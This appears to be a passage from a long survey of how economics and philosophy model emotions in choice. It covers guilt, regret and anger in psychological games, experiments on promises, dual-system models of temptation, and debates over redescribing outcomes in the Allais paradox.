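In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of a game, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. A psychological equilibrium also requires everyone's beliefs to be correct, so each player knows what the others will do, what the others believe, and so on. When a player considers whether a different action would be better, they take the others' beliefs as fixed, because the others cannot anticipate the change.

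*Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from the 1989 paper. An author submits a proposal, which goes at random to a strict judge or a kind one. The strict judge always rejects. The kind judge dislikes disappointing a confident author, so he gets a utility of 6c from accepting and 1 from rejecting, where c is the chance of success that he thinks the author expects.

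Rejecting is worth 1 to the kind judge. If everyone expects him to accept, c is 0.5 and accepting is worth 3, so he accepts. If everyone expects him to reject, c is 0 and accepting is worth nothing, so he rejects. Both expectations come true, so both are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, he accepts one time in three. In an ordinary game, his payoffs wouldn't depend on what others expect, so his choice would have a fixed answer.

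The author's utility is 1 + 2c after an acceptance and −8c after a rejection. His average utility is −1 when he has an even chance of acceptance and 0 when he has no chance, so he would rather have no chance than an even one.

### Guilt in a trust game

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula for guilt applies the traveller's utility to any game:

own money − θ × (what the other person expected − what the other person gets).

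The bracket counts as zero if the other person gets more than she expected.

Suppose Ann can end a game at once, so that she and Bob get 5 each, or she can trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can keep 14 and leave her with nothing, or share, so that each gets 10. Let q be the chance of sharing that Ann expected. She then expected to get 10q, so keeping the money is worth 14 − 10θq to Bob and sharing is worth 10. He shares if

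θq ≥ 0.4.

With θ = 1, he shares if he thinks Ann put the chance at 40 per cent or more. With θ = 0.5, he shares only if he thinks she put it at 80 per cent or more. If θ is below 0.4, he never shares.

Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If θ = 1 and both players take it for granted that Bob will share, keeping the money is worth only 4 to him, so he shares. If both take it for granted that he will keep the money, he feels no guilt about doing so, and Ann does not trust him. Bob can sometimes rule out the second case by considering why Ann trusted him. She gave up a sure 5, so 10q must have been at least 5. If θ is above 0.8, that is enough to make him share, and if Ann follows this reasoning she will trust him.

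If Bob shares, he never actually feels guilty. Guilt works here as an anticipated emotion.

In fairness models without beliefs, Bob has a different reason to share. In the model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a person loses some utility for each unit of money he is behind someone else, and some for each unit he is ahead. Bob would be 14 ahead if he kept the money, so he shares if each unit of advantage lowers his utility by at least 4/14, or about 0.29. Ann's expectations and a promise from Bob would make no difference, because they don't change who gets what. Wälde does not count fairness as an emotion.

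Models of reciprocity, which Rabin introduced in 1993, do use beliefs, but the beliefs have the opposite effect. These models assume that people want to be kind to those who have been kind to them. If Ann trusts Bob expecting him to keep everything, she means to give him 14, but if she expects him to share, she means to give him only 10. So the more she expects him to share, the less kind her trust is, and the less reason he has to share.

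### The experiment on promises

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students in California play almost the same game for money. If the player in Bob's role shared, a die roll gave the player in Ann's role $12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. Her average was still $10, but if she got nothing, she could not be sure that he had kept the money. In some sessions, one player could send the other a handwritten note before the game.

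| | Ann's role trusted | Bob's role shared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Notes from Bob's role | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| Notes from Ann's role | 67% | 39% | 26% |

When not trusting paid each player 7 instead of 5, notes from players in Bob's role again raised the rate of sharing, from 25 to 49 per cent. The notes that raised sharing were promises. Across both versions, 79 per cent of the players who promised to share did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who could write but made no promise.

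After everyone had chosen, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the players in Ann's role to guess how many in Bob's role had shared. They then asked the players in Bob's role to guess the average of those guesses, counting only guesses from players who had trusted. Close guesses earned 5 dollars. As the theory predicts, players who shared thought more had been expected of them than players who kept the money did. Without notes, the average guess was 54 per cent for those who shared, against 40 per cent for those who kept it. With notes from the players in Bob's role, the figures were 73 and 45 per cent.

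Charness and Dufwenberg argue that dislike of lying, another possible motive, was not the main reason players kept their promises. Among players with the same guess, those who could send a note were no more likely to share than those who only received one.

The guesses are weaker evidence, because someone who shares may assume that most people would, and that the players in Ann's role know this. The choice would then produce the belief, not the other way round. Psychologists call the tendency to think others are like oneself the false consensus effect, and Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that their design could not rule it out.

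### Guilt when the partner's belief is known

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, removed this problem by telling each decision maker what their partner had guessed. The partners did not know the decision makers would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The three experiments involved 455 students in Sweden and Norway.

| Experiment | Pairs | Correlation between the partner's guess and generosity |
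|---|---|---|
| Dividing 120 Swedish kronor with a stranger | 84 | −0.075 |
| Returning part of 250 Norwegian kroner to someone who had sent 50 | 88 | 0.085 |
| The Californian game, without notes | 44 | −0.071 |

None of these differs significantly from zero. In the third experiment, the players who shared had seen an average guess of 42 per cent and those who kept the money had seen 46 per cent, so the difference found in California did not reappear. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that false consensus may have produced the earlier result, and that any guilt of this sort among their students must be small.

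This is a better test of whether expectations cause generosity, but a modest effect could easily go undetected with 44 pairs. The Californian effect was largest when people made promises, and nobody made one in these experiments.

The evidence on promises is mixed. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the original experiment under stricter anonymity and found statistically indistinguishable results, so the players were not simply trying to impress the experimenters. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and they behaved much as if there had been no messages. If people simply hated to break their word, a ready-made promise should have worked as well as a handwritten one. The results mostly favoured guilt as the explanation, with some sign that people also dislike lying. A later experiment varied what promisers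 thought the other person expected, and this changed whether they kept their promises.

Another reply is that guilt has limits. Battigalli and Dufwenberg suggest that a traveller may find a driver who expects everything in her wallet obnoxious, and give nothing. Some later experimenters found that gifts rise with the recipient's expectations only up to a point and then fall, so an overall correlation could miss the effect of guilt. This does not seem to explain the Swedish result, though, because the correlation was still about zero when Ellingsen and colleagues left out the six recipients who had expected more than half.

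So guilt may well help explain why people keep promises, but there is little evidence that a stranger's expectations make people generous when no one has promised anything.

### Regret and what a player will learn

In games, regret also depends on beliefs. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, define a player's regret as the most he thinks, once the game is over, he could have expected to get by acting differently, minus what he got. That belief depends on what he has learned by then. His utility is his money minus θ times his regret.

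Suppose Bob can take a sure 1 or a gamble that has a 60 per cent chance of paying 2 and otherwise pays nothing. He sees the result if he gambles, but if he takes the sure 1, he may or may not find out what the gamble would have paid.

| | Bob always learns the result | Bob learns it only if he gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | 1 − 0.6θ | 1 − 0.2θ |
| Gamble | 1.2 − 0.4θ | 1.2 − 0.4θ |

If Bob always learns the result, he gambles no matter how much he minds regret. This agrees with the earlier finding that regret proportional to the shortfall never changes a choice. If he can avoid learning the result by taking the sure 1, he compares that 1 with the gamble's average of 1.2 and regrets only 0.2. He then takes the sure 1 if θ is above 1.

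The same effect can change what other people do. Suppose Bob has a job offer from an agency and asks for more time. The chance that he could get a better job elsewhere is between 75 and 86 per cent. The agency would most like him to accept now, but would rather give him time than have him refuse. If it denies his request, he must decide without knowing whether the better job exists.

Suppose he cares enough about regret. If he will later find out about the better job, he would refuse the offer, so the agency gives him time. If he will never find out, he would accept, so the agency denies his request for time. In ordinary game theory, what people learn after the last move cannot affect what they do.

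Regret can also depend on beliefs about other people. An agency that gives Bob time never sees how he would have responded to a denial, so whether it regrets its decision depends on what it believes he would have done.

It also matters whether the options are state-matched. If Bob decides not to buy a share, he can look up the price later to see what he missed. If he stays at home instead of going to a casino, and tosses a coin in his kitchen, he can't learn from the coin how he would have done at the casino.

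### Anger: frustration and blame

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, start from an old idea in psychology, that frustration leads to aggression. They define a player's frustration as

what he expected to get at the start − the most he can still expect to get,

or zero if this is negative. He then chooses the action with the highest value of

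own money − θ × blame × the other person's money,

where θ is his proneness to anger. Blame can be no larger than his frustration. The more he blames the other person, the more he will pay to hurt her.

Suppose Ann can offer Bob a fair split of 2 each, which he accepts automatically, or a greedy split of 3 for her and 1 for him. If she is greedy, he can accept or reject, and rejecting leaves both with nothing. If Bob was sure of a fair offer, his frustration at a greedy one is 2 − 1 = 1. If he blames Ann for all of it, accepting is worth 1 − 3θ, where θ is his sensitivity to anger, and rejecting is worth 0, so he rejects if θ is above 1/3. If he thought the two offers equally likely and planned to accept either, he expected 1.5. His frustration is then 0.5, and he rejects only if θ is above 2/3. If he was sure that Ann would be greedy, he feels no frustration and accepts.

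The game can therefore have two equilibria when θ is above 1/3. In one, everyone expects a greedy offer and Bob accepts it. In the other, everyone expects a fair offer, and Ann makes one because Bob would reject anything less. Bob gets 1 more in the second equilibrium because of his tendency to anger, though he never becomes angry. Battigalli and colleagues prove that in two-player games of this kind, where one person moves and the other responds, a tendency to anger never leaves the responder with less money.

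They compare three ways of assigning blame:

- **Simple anger.** A frustrated person turns on anyone within reach. A handyman who hits his own thumb with a hammer may take it out on his apprentice.
- **Blaming behaviour.** He blames only people who could have prevented his frustration by acting differently, so the apprentice is safe.
- **Blaming intentions.** He blames people only as far as he thinks they meant to give him less. This rules out the equilibrium with the fair offer. If Bob is certain that Ann planned to be fair, he treats a greedy offer as a slip and accepts it.

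Simple anger may be the least reasonable of the three, but it fits some behaviour. Battigalli and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which police received more reports of men assaulting their wives when the local football team lost a game it was favoured to win, though the wives had nothing to do with the result.

In these models, guilt lowers the utility of an outcome, so people act to avoid it. Frustration in the anger model only changes what a person wants to do once his hopes have failed. It is not unpleasant in itself, so nobody tries to avoid it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that this may be too narrow, since frustration probably hurts much as disappointment does. According to an article from Bocconi University about their work, the theory also cannot yet model how anger or anxiety interferes with clear thinking.

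## Emotion as an influence on choosing, not a term in utility

Anger can impair a person's judgement as well as change what she wants, and the models above represent only the second effect. In *Emotions and Economic Theory*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1998) thought that economists overlooked the first effect for emotions in general. When they included an emotion at all, they usually treated it as something that raises or lowers an option's utility. In these models, guilt lowers the utility of stealing, so a thief steals only if the gain outweighs the guilt. Elster accepted that emotions have this effect, but he held that they also change what a person believes, which options she notices and how well she can choose among them.

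Elster tested the cost view with an imaginary pill that removes guilt. Suppose a man wants a library book that is worth 10 to him, and stealing it would bring guilt worth −15. If guilt is only a cost and the pill costs 2, he should take the pill, steal the book and end up 8 ahead. Elster thought that anyone whom guilt can deter would refuse to buy the pill. A modeller can reply that buying it would also bring guilt, but then guilt is no longer an ordinary cost, which a person would gladly pay a little to avoid.

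In his article, Elster asks three questions about emotion and choice. One is whether people can choose their emotions, since some emotions are pleasant and others are useful. In the game with the greedy offer, Bob got a fair split because he was prone to anger, so a placid person would benefit from having a temper. He can't acquire one just by deciding that it would be useful, although people do manage their feelings indirectly, for example by avoiding places that frighten them.

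Emotions may help people choose where reason gives no definite answer. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who feel little when they think about future events, find even trivial decisions difficult. According to *The Multiplicity of Emotions*, emotions give decision makers information about pleasure and pain, speed up choices under time pressure, direct attention, and commit people to moral and social decisions. Only the first of these resembles a term in a utility function.

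For Elster, the most important question is what happens when an emotion and self-interest favour different actions. *Indeterminacy of emotional mechanisms* (Elster, 2012) describes a causal sequence in which a belief triggers an emotion, the emotion triggers a tendency to act, and other motives then strengthen, weaken or block that tendency. A man who thinks a colleague has insulted him becomes angry and feels an urge to hit the colleague, but may hold back because he would lose his job. This description is realistic, but unlike a formula with a number for his anger, it doesn't predict whether he will hit the colleague.

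*Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) replies that the sequence is compatible with choice by expected reward, because an urge changes how rewarding an action is. Hitting someone is more satisfying to an angry man than to a calm one. This puts the emotion back into utility, but the man's utility function now changes with his temper, so we can no longer predict from his calm choices what he will do when he is angry.

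### Risk as feelings

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, apply a similar argument to risk. They accept that people judge an option by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, but add that people react to danger with immediate fear or worry. These feelings also depend on factors such as how easily people can picture the outcome and how soon it may happen. The judgement and the feeling usually agree. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when the two conflict, the feeling often determines what the person does.

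Many people fear flying although they know crashes are very rare, yet have little fear of car accidents, which are more likely. A driver whose car skids may slam on the brakes when she should steer into the skid. Her fear is not a forecast of how she will feel later, and it serves none of her goals. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore prefer to call the result "behaviour" rather than a "decision".

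In their own study, 115 students imagined that they were in a taxi, miles from their destination, and discovered that the driver was drunk. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave an average rating of 3.71 for how worried they would be if they stayed in the taxi, and 3.16 for how worried the average student would be. They also rated themselves more likely than the average student to get out (2.93 against 2.39). Students who saw a larger gap in worry between themselves and the average student tended to see a larger gap in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.58. But the situation was imaginary, and a student who has decided that she would get out may say she would be worried to explain that decision.

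Stronger evidence comes from comparing people's choices for themselves with their choices for others. In a 1995 experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, anxious people chose more cautiously than other people when deciding for themselves, but not when deciding for someone else. If anxiety had only made them think bad outcomes were likelier, they should have been more cautious for the other person too.

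Fear can also help people choose. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues had people draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but sometimes brought losses large enough to lose players money on average. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Patients with prefrontal damage understood the game and wanted to win, but returned to the risky decks soon after each loss and often went bankrupt. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a risky deck, but the patients did not.

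Loewenstein and colleagues grant that the missing fear may not have caused the bad choices, since the damage may have had other effects. They also note that the patients would have done better than the healthy players if the risky decks had paid more on average. Volz and Hertwig (2016) likewise hold that an emotion is neither rational nor irrational in itself and that its influence is reasonable when it suits the environment.

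*The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* (Rick and Loewenstein, 2008) concedes that much of emotion's influence on choice fits a utility model. Anticipated emotions fit easily. The fear an investor feels while thinking about her shares may fit too, if she learns something about her own tastes from it, although economists normally assume that people already know their tastes. A mood with an unrelated cause does not fit. Across 26 countries between 1982 and 1997, stock markets did better on days that were sunny for the time of year, although sunshine does not change what a share will pay.

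Strong bodily states raise the same difficulty. In one experiment, sexually aroused men were less likely than others to say they would use a condom, though they understood the risk of pregnancy just as well. A utility function fitted to answers given in one state would have mispredicted answers given in the other.

Other psychologists doubt that emotions often drive behaviour directly. Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007), in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, argue that emotions affect behaviour mainly through feedback, anticipation and reflection. People notice how an action made them feel, learn from it, and later choose with their future feelings in mind. If this is right, anticipated emotions matter most, and regret theory is roughly right to include them in the utility function.

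Experiments on fear and risk-taking have also had mixed results. Across several experiments with more than 1,900 participants, Alempaki and colleagues reminded people of good or bad experiences before they chose between gambles. The reminders had no systematic effect on how much risk people took, and the results did not support the idea that fear makes investors cautious in bad times. However, people who felt better did take more risk.

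### Vivid prizes and probability

In expected utility theory, a 99 per cent chance of an outcome is 99 times as bad as a 1 per cent chance of it, however horrible the outcome is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether this holds for outcomes that arouse strong feelings. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid losing 20 dollars or getting a brief but painful electric shock.

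| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The price rose 18-fold for the loss of money but by less than half for the shock. Similarly, students were less sensitive to probability when the prize was a $500 coupon for a trip to Paris and Rome than when it was a $500 discount on tuition.

Another experiment offered 40 people a choice between 50 dollars and a kiss from their favourite film star. When either prize was certain, 35 per cent chose the kiss, but when each had a 1 per cent chance, 70 per cent did. The independence axiom rules out this switch, because the second choice differs from the first only in adding the same 99 per cent chance of nothing to both options.

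Loewenstein and colleagues explain fear's insensitivity to probability by mental images. A person pictures a shock the same way whether its chance is 1 or 99 per cent, and she fears what she pictures. In experiments where people waited for a shock, their heart rate and sweating increased with the strength of the shock they expected, but its probability made hardly any difference unless it was zero.

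Rottenstreich and Hsee expressed the effect through probability weights, an idea from the prospect theory that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The value of a chance p of an outcome x becomes

w(p) × u(x),

where w exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that w is flatter in the middle for outcomes that arouse strong feelings. If prices are proportional to these values, the weight of a 1 per cent chance is 0.06 of the weight of a 99 per cent chance for the money, and 0.7 of it for the shock. An extra term in the utility of the shock could not produce this, because it would raise both prices in the same proportion.

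Weights like these can also give the Allais pattern, because a first 1 per cent chance of ending up with nothing is frightening in a way that an increase from 89 to 90 per cent is not. In the first pair, suppose the risky option's 1 per cent chance of nothing counts as 5 per cent, its 10 per cent chance of 5 million counts as 19 per cent, and its 89 per cent chance of 1 million counts as the remaining 76 per cent. With the utilities used above, the option is worth 0.19 × 1.15 + 0.76 = 0.98, less than the safe option's 1. In the second pair, suppose a 10 per cent chance of winning again counts as 19 per cent and an 11 per cent chance counts as 20 per cent. The riskier option is then worth 0.22 and the safer one 0.20.

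But the shock prices do not settle whether emotion belongs in the weights, because utility that depends on beliefs, as in Caplin and Leahy's theory, can produce them as well. A woman who dreads any chance of a shock almost equally may pay 7 dollars to avoid a 1 per cent chance, for peace of mind while she waits, and only 3 dollars more to avoid a shock that is nearly certain. The two explanations can be tested by removing the wait. If she is paying to avoid dread, the price of avoiding the 1 per cent chance should drop, but if her weights are distorted, it should stay high.

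FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the original experiments, from 2018, and records it as a failure. Of the 7,218 people asked the kiss question in that attempt, 47 per cent chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 51 per cent when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original one.

*Valuing Money and Things* offers an explanation that does not involve emotion. A person can roughly multiply 20 dollars by a probability, but has no number to multiply for a kiss or a holiday. Prizes other than money may therefore make people less sensitive to probability whether or not they arouse feelings. This explains the shock prices as well as emotion does. Related findings are more robust. People tend to think that a risky technology must have few benefits, as if a single feeling of liking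 or dislike determined both judgements. Efendic and colleagues (2021) confirmed this tendency in two large studies in *Risky therefore not beneficial*.

### Splitting the person in two

Another response is to model the conflict itself. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2006), in *Negative Emotions, Self-Regulation, and the Law*, argue that lawmakers need a more realistic account of behaviour than standard economic models provide. The two economists had proposed one in 2004, in which a deliberative system and an affective system compete for control. The deliberative system has an ordinary utility function U. The affective system has a motivation function M, which depends on what is in front of the person. She chooses the option x with the highest value of

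U(x) − h × (the highest M available − M(x)).

The bracket is how far x falls short of the option she feels most drawn to, and h measures how hard it is for her to resist her feelings. The value of h is higher when she has used up her willpower or has other things on her mind.

Suppose an angry employee can send her manager a furious email or wait until the next day. On reflection, she assigns waiting a utility of 10 and sending the email 6. Her anger creates a motivation of 20 to send the email and none to wait. Sending the email is worth 6, since she resists nothing, and waiting is worth 10 − 20h, where h measures how hard it is for her to resist each unit of motivation. When she is rested and h is 0.1, waiting is worth 8 and she waits. When she is exhausted and h is 0.3, waiting is worth 4 and she sends the email.

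The highest M available is the same whichever option she takes, so she always chooses the option with the highest U(x) + hM(x). Algebraically, her anger is a term in a sum, but the sum does not represent her own judgement. She thinks waiting is better, and she may regret the email even though it maximised the total. The model also predicts that she will send more furious emails when she is tired, which a fixed anger term would not.

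Rick and Loewenstein describe a similar model of charity, in which a sympathetic but immature emotional system interacts with a mature but uncaring deliberative one. The model accounts for the finding that people give more to one identified victim than to victims described only by statistics.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

If a person can choose against her own judgement, the utility her choices reveal may differ from the utility she gets. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the first decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a choice. They call the second experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels and is what Bentham meant by "utility". A person can report experienced utility from moment to moment, as instant utility, or look back on a whole episode, as remembered utility.

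Memory makes systematic errors. In a 1993 experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they kept the hand in for 30 seconds longer while the water became slightly warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman and colleagues proposed a formal theory in which the total utility of an episode is calculated from the utility of each moment, so that researchers can check whether people choose what is best for them.

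The distinction between decision utility and experienced utility applies to every emotional term in this literature. Loomes and Sugden's regret function belongs to decision utility, because it describes how much the prospect of regret affects a choice. It also depends on the person's forecast of how she will feel, which may be wrong. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) point out that people underestimate how well they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. A woman might therefore pay to avoid a regret that she would hardly have felt, so her payment would be poor evidence of her experience even though it was sound evidence of her decision utility.

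*Back to Kahneman* sets out two conditions for measuring experienced utility. The measure must capture everything relevant about how a moment feels, and each stretch of life must be independent of any others a researcher might combine it with. Regret and disappointment make the second condition hard to meet, because how a result feels depends on what the person chose and expected earlier.

### Utility as nothing but a summary of choice

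The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer objected from the opposite side in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, circulated in 2005. In their view, saying that a person maximises utility means only that her choices are consistent in certain ways. Economics makes no claim about what she feels or what happens in her brain, so evidence about either cannot refute it, and the theory fails only if it predicts the wrong choices.

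On this view, economists don't need to settle some of the disputes above. For example, an economist can use the β in Gul's own theory without knowing whether it measures disappointment or distrust of the stated probabilities, which is a question about psychology. Gul and Pesendorfer also rejected the idea that economists should use people's happiness as a guide to improving their choices, and compared it to therapy.

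They did not ignore inner conflict, however. Their theory of temptation, published in 2001, derives it from people's preferences between menus. A menu is worth

the highest u(x) + v(x) on it − the highest v on it,

where u is the person's utility when nothing tempts her and v measures temptation. If v is hM, this is the same formula as Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's. For the rested employee, with h at 0.1, the menu "email or wait" is worth 8 and the menu "wait" alone is worth 10. She would give up as much as 2 to have a colleague lock her computer. For Gul and Pesendorfer, this payment is what justifies including temptation in the theory, and nobody has to ask her whether she is angry.

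They accepted that psychology can suggest models and that standard theory does not show that people choose what makes them happiest. Their restriction has a practical drawback, because feelings and circumstances can help predict choices that nobody has yet observed. An economist who discovers that share prices rise on sunny days can add the weather to the description of the choice, but researchers looked at the weather because of a hypothesis about mood.

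## Counting feelings as part of the outcome

Gul and Pesendorfer keep feelings out of economics altogether. Several philosophers instead keep the expected-utility formula unchanged and count feelings as part of the outcomes. On this view, someone who makes the Allais choices doesn't violate any axiom, because winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is a different and worse outcome than winning nothing on a long shot.

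In the table of balls, only one entry has to change.

| | Balls 1–10 | Balls 11–99 | Ball 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safe option | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First pair, risky option | 5 million | 1 million | nothing, with regret |
| Second pair, safe option | 1 million | nothing | 1 million |
| Second pair, risky option | 5 million | nothing | nothing |

With the earlier utilities (0 for nothing, 1 for 1 million, 1.15 for 5 million) and a utility of −1 for "nothing, with regret", the risky option in the first pair is worth 0.115 + 0.89 − 0.01 = 0.995, less than the safe option's 1. In the second pair the risky option is still worth more, 0.115 against 0.11. So she maximises expected utility by making the Allais choices, as she would with any utility below −0.5 for the regretful outcome. The sure-thing principle no longer requires matching choices in the two pairs, because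 they now differ on ball 100 as well as on balls 11 to 99.

The philosopher John Broome defended this approach in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Paul Weirich had proposed in 1986 that the risk a person takes should count as one of the consequences. Schwarz writes in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* that the approach is common in philosophy and very uncommon elsewhere.

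### Savage's reply to Allais

Savage kept the description of the outcomes and changed his choice. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs how he did it. Allais gave him the two problems during a lunch break at the 1952 conference, stating the gambles as lists of prizes and probabilities. At first, Savage made the same choices as Allais.

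Savage later pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets gave the same prize whichever option he took, so he considered only the other eleven. On those, both pairs offered the same choice between a certain 500,000 dollars and a 10-in-11 chance of 2,500,000 dollars. He would take the certain 500,000, so he now preferred the safer option in both pairs, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

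He illustrated the error with a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would raise the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems small to him. But then the man realizes that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

Dietrich and colleagues think the same psychology lies behind both cases. Ninety-four dollars looks small next to the price of a car, just as a rise from 89 to 90 per cent in the chance of getting nothing looks small next to a rise from 0 to 1 per cent. But Savage never explained why the comparison that makes the difference look large is the correct one. He admitted that he still felt drawn to his first choices, and that in an important sense preferences cannot be mistaken.

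Savage's table of tickets also changes the problem for anyone who fears regret. Regret theory can produce the Allais pattern when the options are drawn separately, but when one ticket determines the outcome of both options, it implies the same choice in both pairs. A person who fears regret could therefore follow Savage's reasoning and reverse her second choice even though her original answer was not a mistake, because she has learned from the table that she will find out what the option she rejected would have paid.

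### The emptiness objection

Howard Raiffa, an American decision analyst who agreed with Savage that the Allais pattern is a mistake, considered redescribing consequences in 1968 but complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 Amos Tversky made the general point that if nothing limits how a theorist may describe consequences, some description will always satisfy the axioms. The theory then neither predicts what people do nor provides guidance on what they should do.

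Suppose an outcome includes the option that produced it, so that winning nothing from the first risky option is a different outcome from winning nothing from the second. Someone might make the reverse of the Allais choices, risky in the first pair and safe in the second. If every outcome of the options she chose has a utility of 1, and every outcome of the options she rejected has a utility of 0, then her chosen options have an expected utility of 1 and the others 0, whatever the probabilities. A similar assignment fits any ranking of options.

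The philosopher Lara Buchak calls this "belief and desire proliferation", because so many probabilities and utilities fit the same choices. Richard Pettigrew explains in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, that this is a problem for people who want to predict behaviour, because no outcome belongs to more than one option, and so a person's choice between two options gives no information about her choice between two others.

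Broome saw that transitivity becomes empty in the same way. He imagined Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, visit Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. If staying at home is a different outcome depending on what he turned down, his preferences are no longer circular. From best to worst, he ranks staying at home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering. His explanation is plausible, but anyone with circular preferences could give one like it, including the person in the regret section who preferred the sure sum to the likely bet, the likely bet to the long shot, and the long shot to the sure sum.

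### Three rules for telling outcomes apart

Philosophers have tried to limit redescription with rules for the individuation of outcomes, that is, for deciding when two outcomes count as different. Baccelli and Mongin compare three, two of them in Buchak's wording:

- **Broome's rule.** Two outcomes are different exactly when something about them would justify preferring one to the other.
- **James Dreier's rule.** They are different if and only if the person actually prefers one to the other.
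- **Philip Pettit's rule.** They are different if and only if they differ in properties that the person wants or wants to avoid.

In the Allais case, Broome's rule lets regret count as part of the outcome only if it is rational to mind missing a sure million. If regret is unpleasant, it surely is rational to prefer winning nothing without regret to winning nothing with it, so the rule permits this redescription. But Dreier objects that this does not show that a particular person is rational. One person might make the Allais choices because she dreads regret, and another because she muddled the probabilities. Broome's rule allows both sets of choices, although the second person has no preference about regret that could justify hers.

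Schwarz objects to Broome's rule. Suppose that rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, but someone prefers one of them and pays to get it. Broome's rule gives the two outcomes the same utility, so it implies that she fails to maximise expected utility. Schwarz thinks that she acts as she should, given her preference, and that the preference itself is irrational.

Dreier's rule avoids both objections, but applying it requires knowing what the person prefers, and Dreier would find out by asking her. This may work in Maurice's case, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it works for Allais's gambles. A person may readily say that she avoided the first gamble because she would have regretted losing. She is much less likely to say that she regards the "nothing" on ball 100 as a different outcome in the two pairs, which is a theorist's distinction. Her fear of regret could affect her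 choices in other ways, some of which don't change the outcomes.

Pettit's rule, they argue, should give the same answer as Dreier's, because the properties a person cares about are her reasons for preferring one outcome to another. The rule is still useful because applying it requires us to say exactly what she minds on ball 100. If she minds that the other option would have paid a million on the same ball, she should mind it in both pairs, because the safe option pays a million on ball 100 in both. The table at the start of this section is therefore right only if she minds having given up a guarantee.

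Baccelli and Mongin would choose Dreier's rule if they had to choose, but would use Broome's where nobody can ask the person. The 2017 article *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* concludes instead that standard decision theory cannot judge whether a description of a problem is legitimate, because it assumes that the description already contains everything that matters to the person.

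### Outcomes that are not available everywhere

Even a good rule leaves a structural difficulty. As Ahmed's review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* explains, the acts in Savage's theory are all the possible ways of assigning outcomes to states. A person must have preferences among all of them, including those nobody would ever offer her. With three prizes as outcomes and the three groups of balls in the Allais table as states, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 acts. Adding "nothing, having missed a sure million" as a fourth outcome makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

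One of the 37 new acts gives that outcome on every ball. Savage's theory requires her to compare it with, for example, an act that gives plain "nothing" on every ball. But if those are her two options, she was not offered a sure million and cannot have missed one. Disappointment raises the same problem. "Nothing, after a 99 per cent chance of winning" cannot be certain, because a person who is certain to get nothing had no chance of winning.

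Savage needs these comparisons because he ranks outcomes by which one the person would choose if she could have either for certain, and he measures utilities by comparing acts that mix outcomes. Without such comparisons, the −1 assigned to "nothing, with regret" is based on the choice it is meant to explain.

Whether this problem is fatal depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that a view popular among economists treats preferences as dispositions to choose, while most philosophers and decision theorists treat them as judgements about which option is better. On the second view, a person can prefer getting nothing without regret to getting nothing with regret, even if nobody could offer her that choice. But defending Savage's axioms this way means giving up his aim of inferring preferences from decisions rather than introspection.

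### Baccelli and Mongin's dilemma

Baccelli and Mongin think that even the best rule would leave three faults, because the rules only permit or forbid each redescription as it stands.

The table at the start of this section is incomplete because it puts regret in only one cell. To be consistent, it should also include regret for balls 1 to 10 of the safe option, where the chooser wins 1 million but could have won 5 million. Suppose this regret lowers the utility of the million from 1 to 0.95. The safe option is then worth 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 = 0.995, exactly as much as the risky one, and with any stronger regret the chooser would take the gamble.

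**The redescription is logically trivial.** It protects the sure-thing principle only by ensuring that the principle implies nothing about the Allais pairs. Baccelli and Mongin want the principle, together with her first choice, to imply her second. They compare the redescription to a scientist who dismisses a failed prediction because the experimental conditions were not quite right. The scientist may be correct, but the result remains unexplained.

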